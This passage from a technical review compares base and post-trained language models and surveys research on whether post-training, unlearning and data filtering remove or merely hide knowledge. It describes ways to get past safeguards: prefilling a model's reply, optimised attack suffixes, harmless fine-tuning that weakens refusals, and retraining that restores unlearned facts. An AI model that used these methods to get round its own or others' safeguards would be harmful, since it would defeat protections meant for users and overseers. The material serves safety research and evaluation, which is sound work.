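Across the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, the base model did better in almost every direct comparison, but the gaps were small. The average Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values) was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. If the losses followed bell curves with equal spread, then at a gap of 0.11 a randomly chosen loss from the post-trained model would exceed one from the base model about 53% of the time.

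The gap has grown, though, for Qwen models trained to follow instructions, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept getting closer to human behaviour. It was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Overconfidence may explain part of the gap, since loss heavily penalises a confident wrong prediction. But post-trained models also ranked the human response first less often, which overconfidence alone wouldn't cause.

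Adding a participant's age, nationality and other details to the prompt barely helped either kind of model, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. One further-trained model, Centaur, did predict responses better, by an average of 0.28 in experiments it hadn't seen. Researchers had fine-tuned it on some of these experiments. Further training can therefore make a model more human-like if that is its aim.

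Shapira and colleagues compared how well 120 base models and post-trained versions from the same developers predicted people's strategic decisions, in which people bluff, retaliate and hold grudges. The 10,050 decisions came from repeated games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and cooperation that people played against language models, mostly without knowing their opponents were models. For each decision, the team took the probabilities a model gave to the available choices. They judged the base or post-trained version better if its probabilities correlated more strongly with the human choices.

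| Decisions | Base model won | Post-trained model won |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Repeated persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Repeated negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-choice games | 81 | 13 |
| Two-choice games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models predicted people's choices in repeated games better than their post-trained versions in 213 comparisons and worse in 22. They still led by about five to one when both versions received the same plain prompt or the same chat format, so the prompt didn't create the advantage. The count excludes pairs in which either model gave less than 80% of its probability to valid choices or neither predicted people well, so it describes base models that could already handle the format.

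The post-trained models were better at predicting people's choices in lotteries and in all 12 types of game that were played only once. They also won on the first round of bargaining (61 to 32), negotiation (39 to 33) and persuasion (30 to 23). From the second round on, base models won on bargaining by 82 to 4. Shapira and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how people should act from how they do act. In single games, human choices correlated fairly well (0.62) with the equilibrium that game theory prescribes, and post-trained models' predictions were closer to that equilibrium than base models' were. Once players have a history with each other, their behaviour moves away from what game theory prescribes. General damage from post-training can't explain these results, because it should have hurt predictions for single games and lotteries too.

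The two studies seem to disagree about simple choices, since Binz and colleagues found that base models did better in every type of experiment, including risky choices. But their records cover whole sessions, so most responses follow many earlier ones by the same person, whereas the other study treated each lottery separately. The studies also used different measures, loss and correlation, and overconfidence raises loss but doesn't necessarily reduce a correlation. A base model is probably the better starting point for simulating a long interaction, while a post-trained model may be better at predicting a single, simple decision.

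### Using or releasing a base model as it is

A base model's output is more varied partly because post-training concentrates probability on replies that people rate highly. A standard form of reinforcement learning holds the model close to its starting point while rewarding good replies. In theory, the best result is:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

Here β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the base model. Suppose a base model gives three kinds of reply probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. If β is 0.5, training moves them to about 78%, 17% and 4%, so a user will rarely see the third kind. A novelist who wants unusual drafts or a researcher simulating a population may therefore prefer the base model.

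A base model can continue a legal contract, a teenager's diary or an extremist's leaflet, so it has no stable character. Its apparent opinions change with the document, though the choice of pretraining text can shift them overall. A company that used one for customer service would need a prompt that set up a polite exchange every time, and even then the text might turn into something else. A developer who releases the weights can't rely on any refusals the model produces, because users control the prompt and the first words of the reply. It is safer to assume that users can get the model to reveal whatever it knows.

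A badly prompted base model can seem to know less than it does. It may respond to a bare question with more questions, and a prompt that leads to a short answer may hide an ability that another prompt would reveal. This error is dangerous for a developer checking a filter, who may conclude that the filter kept out knowledge the model has. A low score is more convincing when the test uses worked examples, several prompt formats and direct readings of the answer probabilities.

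## What knowledge does post-training leave in place?

A post-trained model can also seem to know less than it does, because post-training may change the model's answers without changing its knowledge. Some researchers go further and argue that post-training mostly selects among abilities the base model already has. If they are right, refusal training hides dangerous knowledge without removing it.

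### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (2023) gives the best-known version of this claim, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment (here, training it as an assistant) only teaches it which of its many formats to use with people. If so, a few examples should be enough to align a model. The LIMA team fine-tuned a base model on 1,000 diverse prompts with responses in one helpful style. They collected most of these examples from question-and-answer forums or wrote them themselves. The resulting model followed instructions well.

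*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), by Lin and colleagues, got assistant-like answers from base models without further training, using a carefully designed prompt. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews this line of work and concludes that much of the difference between base and chat models lies in a small set of stylistic tokens, but argues that reasoning may be less superficial.

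Critics reply that on many tasks a model keeps improving through far more fine-tuning than 1,000 examples, which would be odd if the ability were already there. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, blame the disagreement on vague words such as "knowledge" and propose a measure:

complexity of a task, given a model = length of the shortest program that uses the model and reaches a chosen score

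The program's length includes any examples, prompts or weight changes it needs, but not the model's weights or standard software. Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one when a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the team looked for short ones that worked, which gives an upper limit on the shortest program's length.

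Programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of the tasks tested, which covered mathematics, translation and following instructions. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, about 90,000 times as much. A program that small can't contain the ability to translate, so most of that ability must come from the model. But 151 kilobytes can hold about 25,000 words of plain text, which is plenty for a laboratory protocol. The result is therefore much stronger evidence that broad skills come from the model than that particular facts do.

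The critics are also partly right about peak performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to get the best scores from pretrained models, and the largest programs approach the size of a small model. After post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same scores. Post-training made the abilities much easier to use, but it may also have supplied some of what the longer programs contained.

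Post-training also changes more than the format. Shapira and colleagues tried ten versions of their prompt, including some that told the model to act selfishly or emotionally. Base models still predicted people's bargaining and negotiation decisions better than post-trained models did in 959 of 1,003 comparisons, so none of these prompts restored what the post-trained models had lost.

### Success in one attempt and in many

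The sharpest dispute over the selection claim is about reasoning. Reinforcement learning that automatically checks final answers greatly raises mathematics and programming scores, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches models to solve new problems or makes them more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve.

To tell these apart, researchers compare success in one attempt (pass@1) with success in at least one of k attempts (pass@k). If a model solves a problem with probability p each time, then:

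pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 3% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves 50 of them 80% of the time and never solves the other 50. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 3% to 40%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would solve nearly all 100, while the trained model would solve only 50.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern, though less extreme, across several model families and six mathematics benchmarks. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model could solve about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts. The team concluded that the trained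 models' reasoning was already present in the base models and that training had narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

A newer study, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), finds the same convergence but little narrowing. It tested two Qwen3 models on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition.

| Attempts per problem | 4B, base | 4B, after reinforcement learning | 8B, base | 8B, after reinforcement learning |
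|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.8% | 28.3% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 38.6% | 50.1% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 50.2% | 57.4% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 68.3% | 66.8% |

Reinforcement learning nearly doubled the smaller model's success rate on a single attempt, but the trained model no longer had an advantage by 256 attempts. A model can solve different problems after training even if the total stays the same. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that more questions lost a verified solution after training than gained one.

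The evidence for individual problems also favours selection. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved each at least once in 64 attempts. In another experiment, much of the early gain came from learning the required answer format. But after training seemed to have stalled, another 2,000 steps raised accuracy under lenient grading from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training did improve the model's reasoning somewhat.

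### Right answers from wrong reasoning

With enough attempts, a model can get a problem right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. A base model's guesses aren't random, and many repeat, but its score at 256 attempts probably includes some luck.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore count an attempt as successful only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. On this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Another language model judged the reasoning, and the team checked some of its judgments by hand. It might still approve trained models' reasoning more often because that reasoning is easier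 to follow.

Wen and colleagues also explain how a checker that never reads the reasoning can improve it. Suppose correct reasoning reaches the right answer with probability α and faulty reasoning with the lower probability β, and a share p of attempts reason correctly. The average reward for correct reasoning, compared with the average for all attempts, is:

extra reward = (1 − p) × (α − β)

This is positive, so training makes correct reasoning more common. But the argument is also consistent with the selection claim, because it describes training as reinforcing reasoning the model already produces.

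Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the solutions to the hardest problems themselves. On a school mathematics test, the base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it got right, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On AIME, the figures were five of six and four of six. These samples are small, but they don't suggest that the base models depended more on luck. In programming, where passing a set of tests by chance is nearly impossible, the models without the further training also caught up with the trained ones, but they had already had instruction training, so the result is weaker evidence about base models.

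### A few decisions in a long answer

One simple way to select would be to make a model's most likely answers even more likely. Zhang and colleagues did this to the base models without training them, by sampling whole answers in proportion to the fourth power of their original probability. On MATH-500, this raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% after reinforcement learning. On AIME, the sampling method gave no consistent improvement. Reinforcement learning must therefore do more than make a model's most likely answers more likely.

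Zhang and colleagues then had the base model write each answer, but used the trained model's first choice of token wherever it differed from the base model's. This replaced only about 4% of tokens but raised the success rate on a single attempt from 10.0% to 18.4%, which is 90% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. The substitutions also nearly doubled the length of the answers, because each one changed what the base model wrote next.

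In a sample of successful answers, three quarters of the substituted tokens were ordinary changes of wording. Making the base model begin with "Alright" gave about a third of the improvement, much as "Okay" had helped the Olmo 3 base model. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate how the trained model checks its work, more than halved the base model's score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may make a model better at detecting errors in its reasoning.

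The mixture solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, more than either model alone, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues warn that these results don't prove the trained model found reasoning that the base model could never produce. The base model could write nearly all of a good solution, but it still needed the trained model to identify which tokens to change. Whether that is a new ability or better use of an old one depends partly on how we define ability.

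### Building new methods from familiar steps

Tasks that researchers design themselves give better evidence that reinforcement learning can add something, because the researchers know exactly what the model saw in pretraining. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, pretrained a model on an artificial language with rules for replacing strings of letters. The model saw only single steps, such as "ae" becoming "c" and "bc" becoming "a". Reinforcement learning then rewarded it only for reducing a long string to the right final letter. On the harder problems, the model didn't have enough space to write out every step.

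The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a", and it reused these shortcuts on new problems. Reinforcement learning had added an efficient procedure for using rules the model learned in pretraining. Abdulsalam and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained Qwen3 4B to simplify logic circuits.

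Training the model to imitate its own successful attempts improved it faster at first but soon stopped working, because a successful attempt can contain invalid steps, and the model copied those too. Reinforcement learning compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it can discourage steps that occur mostly in failures.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a proof that this type of training makes no progress when the base model never produces a correct answer. A very small chance of success is nearly as bad in practice. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and training uses eight attempts per problem, only about 0.08% of those sets of eight will include a correct answer to learn from.

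Experiments on combining skills show that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the starting model. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models had to apply four operations in a row to a string, such as shifting its letters and changing their case. Reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3%. Brief training on worked combinations raised it to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen two-part problems learned to solve longer ones through reinforcement learning, while models that had seen only the separate parts didn't improve. However, an earlier study by Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could teach models to combine skills they already had. The findings may conflict because some starting models combined skills correctly by chance more often than others.

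Researchers can also help a model learn to solve problems that it fails on every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gave a model a little guidance from a teacher on problems slightly too hard for it, which improved success within 256 attempts more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning did. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model in stages, and the model reached a 100% pass rate on a family of synthetic problems designed to require new strategies.

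The evidence suggests that a modest amount of reinforcement learning mostly makes models more reliable at familiar mathematics. It can also produce new methods when the model already has the component skills and sometimes succeeds at the task. These experiments used models of up to 32 billion parameters, so they don't show what much longer training does to the largest models.

The dispute matters less for the facts a virology filter is meant to remove, because reinforcement learning can teach a model an arbitrary measurement only if the checker already contains the right value. A model is more likely to gain missing knowledge by training on examples. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning outperformed its base model however many attempts both were given, unlike models trained only with reinforcement learning.

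### Fine-tuning as a thin wrapper

Developers also use post-training to stop a model from using an ability. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) examines what this can do inside small models with known abilities. One model could count how often a letter such as "a" occurred in a string. The researchers fine-tuned it to count "b" instead, using strings that always had the same number of b's more than a's. If that number was two, the model could keep counting a's and add two.

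Fine-tuning often made only a minimal change to a model, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. Judging by its behavior, the model seemed to have swapped one ability for another, but disabling a few weights or neurons, or training it a little further, was often enough to bring the original ability back. The team also found supporting evidence in language models trained on simple children's stories.

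The experiment shows how a model can behave as if it had lost an ability that is still almost entirely intact. This may explain why harmless fine-tuning on another subject can weaken a safeguard. But the experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning always produces a wrapper, because the fixed difference between the letters made a wrapper an easy solution.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found something similar with toxic language. They identified groups of weights in GPT-2 medium that make insults and obscenities more likely, then trained the model to prefer harmless continuations to toxic ones. On prompts that usually lead to extremely toxic text, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights that promote toxic words had barely changed, but the model activated them less. When the researchers made these weights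 easier to activate, the toxic output returned.

A later paper, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), corrects part of this explanation. Across several models, lower activity in the most toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity, so most of the effect came from changes elsewhere. The mechanism is therefore more complicated than a simple bypass, but this doesn't contradict the finding that the toxic weights survive training. These experiments concern toxicity, which is a propensity, and don't test whether a model keeps specific facts.

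### What censored models know but do not state

Chinese developers train their models to avoid or distort subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Researchers can use these models to study hidden factual knowledge in real products. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested two Qwen3 models on 90 questions about such subjects. They checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts they had collected from an uncensored model and verified with another.

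The Qwen models often refused or made false claims, but sometimes gave the correct facts. A model that had never learned a specific fact would be unlikely to produce it. The models also gave more truthful answers when the researchers left out the usual chat format, included examples of truthful answers on other subjects, or fine-tuned the models on general honesty data. Neither the examples nor the fine-tuning data covered the censored subjects, so they couldn't have supplied the facts. The most effective methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but none eliminated false answers.

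When Casademunt and colleagues asked a censored model to judge whether its own earlier answers were false, it was nearly as accurate as an uncensored model. The model could therefore use what it knew to judge an answer even when it hadn't used that knowledge to write one.

The study doesn't measure censored models' overall knowledge. The team chose questions that often produced false answers and preferred those that sometimes produced true ones, so the questions probably underrepresent subjects on which the models have no knowledge. Some false answers may also come from pretraining, since a model trained on official Chinese sources would learn their version of events alongside others.

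A smaller set of tests shows how hard it is to interpret a wrong answer. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) compares the probabilities that models give to true and false statements about 31 politically sensitive facts. An 8-billion-parameter model strongly preferred the true statement that the Chinese government had used soldiers against civilian protesters at Tiananmen Square. On a more provocative item, it strongly preferred a false statement to the true one that China censors discussion of the massacre. The model may have been hiding what it knew about the censorship, or it may have learned less about it. We can't tell which from these results, because the two items test different facts.

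### Testing whether knowledge is hidden or gone

Retraining can separate these explanations, but a model retrained on the missing facts may learn them again. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) avoids this problem by applying unlearning to a large set of facts that are unrelated to each other, retraining the model on some of them, and testing it only on the rest. The date of one event doesn't reveal the year of an unrelated event, so if retraining on the first allows the model to date the second, the second date must have remained in the model's weights after unlearning.

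Deeb and Roger used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), the method introduced with WMDP, disrupts the model's internal activity on the forget domain. Another method trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly, and the third trains it on wrong answers. The facts included the years of twentieth-century events, general knowledge from MMLU, and WMDP questions from which the researchers had removed closely related items. In each case, they retrained on 628 facts and tested 157 others. They measured the result as:

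recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods when unlearning had done little damage to other knowledge, so most of the information had survived. Even when the researchers made RMU strong enough to ruin the model's general knowledge, retraining brought back much of its ability to date events. RepNoise, a method other researchers had designed to resist fine-tuning, also failed the test.

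The formula slightly overstates recovery because it counts correct guesses. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean the unlearned model had regained 81% of the original's lead over chance, which would still be most of the knowledge.

Deeb and Roger also used birth years they had invented for random names. After a model that had never seen these years was retrained on some of them, it scored at most 31.2% on the rest, not far above chance. This confirms that the test itself doesn't teach the missing facts. A model should score roughly the same if a filter removed every trace of a set of facts from its pretraining data.

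Deeb and Roger also taught a model the invented birth years by fine-tuning and then applied three unlearning methods. Two of the methods had recovery rates below 35%, which is about what a model would get by guessing, so they seem to have removed nearly all the information. The third, RMU, still had a high recovery rate. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts are easier to erase when learned by fine-tuning because it stores them more superficially than pretraining does, which fits Jain and colleagues' idea of a wrapper. A developer who tests an unlearning method on newly taught facts may therefore overestimate how well it works on facts from pretraining.

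A high recovery rate is strong evidence that a model still has the knowledge, but a low rate is weaker evidence that it doesn't. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not recover the others. The test also works badly for skills such as programming, because training a model on one part of a skill also improves the rest.

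## Does filtering also control toxicity, refusals and other behaviour?

Filtering affects a model's behaviour less predictably than its knowledge of facts. A model trained on text containing less abuse writes less abuse, but it may also be worse at recognising abuse and harder to correct in post-training. Several teams got a safer finished model by adding text about bad behaviour, or explanations of why it is bad, than by removing such text.

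### Less abuse, and less ability to recognise it

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on filtered versions of two public corpora, C4 and the Pile. They scored documents for toxicity with the Perspective classifier and removed those above a chosen threshold. Models trained with stricter filters wrote toxic text less often but were also worse at identifying it, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples of abuse. On every detection test, the best model was trained with an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

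The toxicity filter also lowered most scores on questions that had nothing to do with toxicity. The strictest version kept 61% of C4 and reduced average question-answering performance by 2.7%, whereas the inverse filter kept 92% and raised it by 1.7%. Longpre and colleagues note that having less text may explain part of the loss, but it can't explain all of it, because a quality filter that removed over half of C4 slightly improved question answering and also improved toxicity detection. A toxicity filter also removes some of the best-written text. Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents scored better on text quality than documents with low toxicity, partly because books contain a lot of both good prose and offensive language.

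Their advice was to preserve a model's ability to detect toxicity during pretraining, and to leave the control of toxic output to later methods.

### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether toxic text in pretraining helps those later methods. (They are a different team from the makers of WMDP.) They trained models of about 1 billion parameters, using the OLMo-1B design, on 20 billion tokens of C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The proportion of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%, but the amount of C4 stayed fixed, so a loss of clean text couldn't explain any difference. They trained each mixture twice, from different random starting points.

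The team then tried to make the models less toxic in four ways. They used a prompt asking for respectful output, standard post-training on example answers, standard post-training on preferences, and steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it generates text but doesn't change its weights. To steer a model, they found the direction in its activity that best separates toxic from harmless text, then pushed the activity away from the toxic side in the 30 places where that separation was clearest.

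The table compares the model trained on clean text with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. The toxicity scores come from Perspective and run from 0 to 100. ToxiGen prompts concern minority groups, and RTP stands for RealToxicityPrompts. The loss is on ordinary web text, so a rise means the treatment damaged the model's general ability.

| Treatment | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RTP | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RTP | 10% 4chan: loss |
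|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Example answers | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

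The 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the clean model without treatment, but less toxic when both were given the same treatment, whichever one was used. The benefit peaked at around 10% 4chan text for steering and 10–15% for preference training. It shrank at higher percentages, but those models still did better than the clean one.

Strong steering badly damaged the 4chan model, so the steering results look better than they are. The model's loss rose to 3.23, a perplexity of about 25, compared with 14 before steering. It is fairer to compare medium steering of the 4chan model with strong steering of the clean model, because they left almost the same loss (2.85 and 2.88). In that comparison, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but no better on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Preference training gives stronger evidence for the idea. With it, the 4chan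 model's toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts was less than half the clean model's, and their losses differed by only 0.02.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 harmful requests, each followed by text that an algorithm had optimised to obtain a harmful answer. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the clean one. With 200 requests, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

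### Why toxic text might make toxicity easier to remove

The proposed explanation starts from the fact that a model has to represent far more concepts than its internal activity has dimensions. Concepts therefore have to share directions. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other:

entanglement of concept i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

Here v_i is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1, so entanglement ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same direction). Suppose toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8 with a harmless concept such as medical frankness. Pushing the model's activity 10 units away from toxicity then also moves it 8 units along the direction for medical frankness. If the entanglement were 0.3, it would move only 3 units along that direction.

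To test whether rare concepts are more entangled, the team trained tiny models with four internal dimensions on 12 patterns and varied how often some of the patterns occurred. Some entanglement was unavoidable, because 12 directions in four dimensions have an average entanglement of at least 0.43 however they are arranged. The rare patterns were more entangled than the rest, and their entanglement fell towards the average as they became more common. Similarly, training on a corpus with almost no toxic text might leave toxicity more entangled with other concepts.

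The evidence from the larger models is indirect. The team trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of each attention head (a component that carries information between words). Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the clean model, and more heads gave highly accurate results. This suggests that the 4chan model represented toxicity more clearly, but it doesn't measure entanglement. The losses in the table seem to be evidence against the explanation. Weak steering raised loss equally in both models, but medium and strong steering raised it about twice as much in the 4chan model, where less entanglement should have meant fewer side effects. The same steering setting may have a stronger effect in a model where the toxicity direction is more pronounced, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

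### Rewriting harmful text

A developer can also keep harmful material in the corpus but change what a model learns from it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on web text that classifiers had scored from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). They used a language model to rewrite text scored 1 to 3 so that it explained the risks or context. For example, a bare web page offering a picture postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the picture shows and why the lynching happened. Text scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other refuses and explains why. The team then turned these dialogues into articles on ethics, which they call moral education.

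They also inserted a warning tag at a random 5% of positions in unsafe passages. A model trained this way learns to predict the tag when text is becoming harmful. While the model writes, software can check how probable the tag is after each possible continuation and discard the half where the tag is most probable.

After ordinary safety training, all the models complied with few harmful requests, so the team compared them after further fine-tuning on school mathematics, which weakened their refusals.

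| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text (score 0) | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. That may be right, but keeping only text with a score of 0 also removes much history, news and science. A five-point difference between two models is also modest evidence. The improvements from added text are larger and more consistent. Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the largest gain, but in their figures the refusal dialogues lowered the rate by more (8.5 points against 5.1). These dialogues closely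 resemble what safety training teaches, so much of the benefit may come from starting refusal training earlier.

The effect was visible before any post-training. When the team rephrased harmful requests as text to complete, the standard base model produced harmful completions 44% of the time, compared with 11% for the base model with the full set of changes.

### Precise facts and general tendencies

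These results seem to conflict with the success of biothreat filtering. O'Brien and colleagues conjecture that filtering works on precise facts from a small set of documents but not on propensities, which would reconcile the two. On this view, a model may need to have seen bad behaviour to avoid it, but it can refuse to explain how to enhance a virus without knowing how.

O'Brien and colleagues tested part of this conjecture on two of Maini and colleagues' instruction-trained models, one trained on unfiltered text and the other on text filtered for toxicity and harm. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune to give harmful answers, and it was substantially easier to get such answers from it by putting examples of them in the prompt. Circuit breaking, by contrast, protected both models. These results fit the conjecture, but the models were small, and the team warns against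 assuming that large ones would behave the same way.

Many harmful requests involve both a fact and a tendency. For example, a model can help someone poison a relative only if it has learned which substance would work and tends to answer such requests. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang et al., 2026) studies such cases in an artificial world of invented drugs and their effects, some of them dangerous. The paper classes "drug B leads to heart failure" as safe, because patients need to know about side effects, but classes the reverse, "heart failure can be caused by drug B", as harmful, because it answers a request for a way to hurt someone.

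The team pretrained 135-million-parameter models on different versions of this world's text and trained them to refuse harmful questions. They then tried two attacks, writing the first words of the model's reply for it and fine-tuning the model on harmless data.

| Pretraining text | Success when the attacker starts the reply | Success after harmless fine-tuning | Accuracy on safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|
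| Harmful statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% | 73.5% |
| Harmful statements rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% | not given in the comparison |
| All mention of dangerous effects removed | near zero | near zero | 53.9% |
| Harmful statements removed, safety checks added | 7.6% | 2.2% | 75.0% |

Removing the harmful statements left the same facts in the corpus in a different order, and the models learned to reverse them. Filtering alone stopped the attacks only when it removed the facts altogether, which lowered the models' scores on safe questions by nearly 20 points. This supports the idea that filtering works on facts if it removes them in every form. It also explains why rewriting helped Maini and colleagues but did worse than plain removal here. A warning that a drug causes heart failure still names the drug, which is all an attacker needs in this setup.

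The safety checks in the last row are short verdicts, "safe" or "unsafe", that the team inserted at regular intervals in the training text. The model learns to produce them as it writes and to stop after an "unsafe" one. The method also worked on real web text in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which was better at resisting attacks on its prompts and replies than the model Maini and colleagues released. As in the 4chan experiment, the researchers controlled a tendency by giving the model more information about it.

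### Refusing questions on a removed subject

If a model has to understand a subject to refuse questions about it, a virology filter could make refusals less reliable. Rathi and Radford tested this with the chat-trained versions of their largest medical models. They fine-tuned each one to refuse common health questions with a single sentence and answer ordinary requests normally, then tested it on new questions of both kinds. They repeated the training three times with different random seeds.

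The model trained with medical tokens removed refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, while the model trained with loss masking refused them slightly less often. Neither refused ordinary requests notably more often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

Rathi and Radford's explanation is that refusing a removed subject is easier than recognising toxicity. A model that has never been trained on medical words can learn to refuse whenever a question contains unfamiliar ones. Toxic remarks mostly use familiar words, so recognising them requires understanding how the words are used. They found support for this by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. With the filtered models, the classifiers separated medical from non-medical text nearly as well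 as they did with the unfiltered model, but they struggled to separate neurology from infectious disease.

This may also explain why document filtering did so badly. The model trained with it had still seen medical words in the remaining documents, so those words weren't reliably unfamiliar, but it had learned too little medicine to recognise the subject by its meaning. Rathi and Radford didn't test this explanation.

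Their result is compatible with the distinction between facts and tendencies, since they removed facts and the tendency to refuse survived. But it also shows that the choice of filter matters. O'Brien and colleagues and Chen and colleagues tested biothreat filters that remove whole documents. The problem might be smaller with those filters because they cover much narrower subjects than medicine, but both teams mainly tested knowledge.

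Refusal based on unfamiliar words is also crude. If the filter removed text about both weapons and vaccines, a model that can't tell the two apart can't refuse a question about weapons and answer one about vaccines. A harmful request in everyday language might also contain no unfamiliar words. This experiment used only harmless questions that the researchers chose to treat as forbidden, so it didn't test requests from people trying to avoid a refusal.

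### What models learn from text about AI

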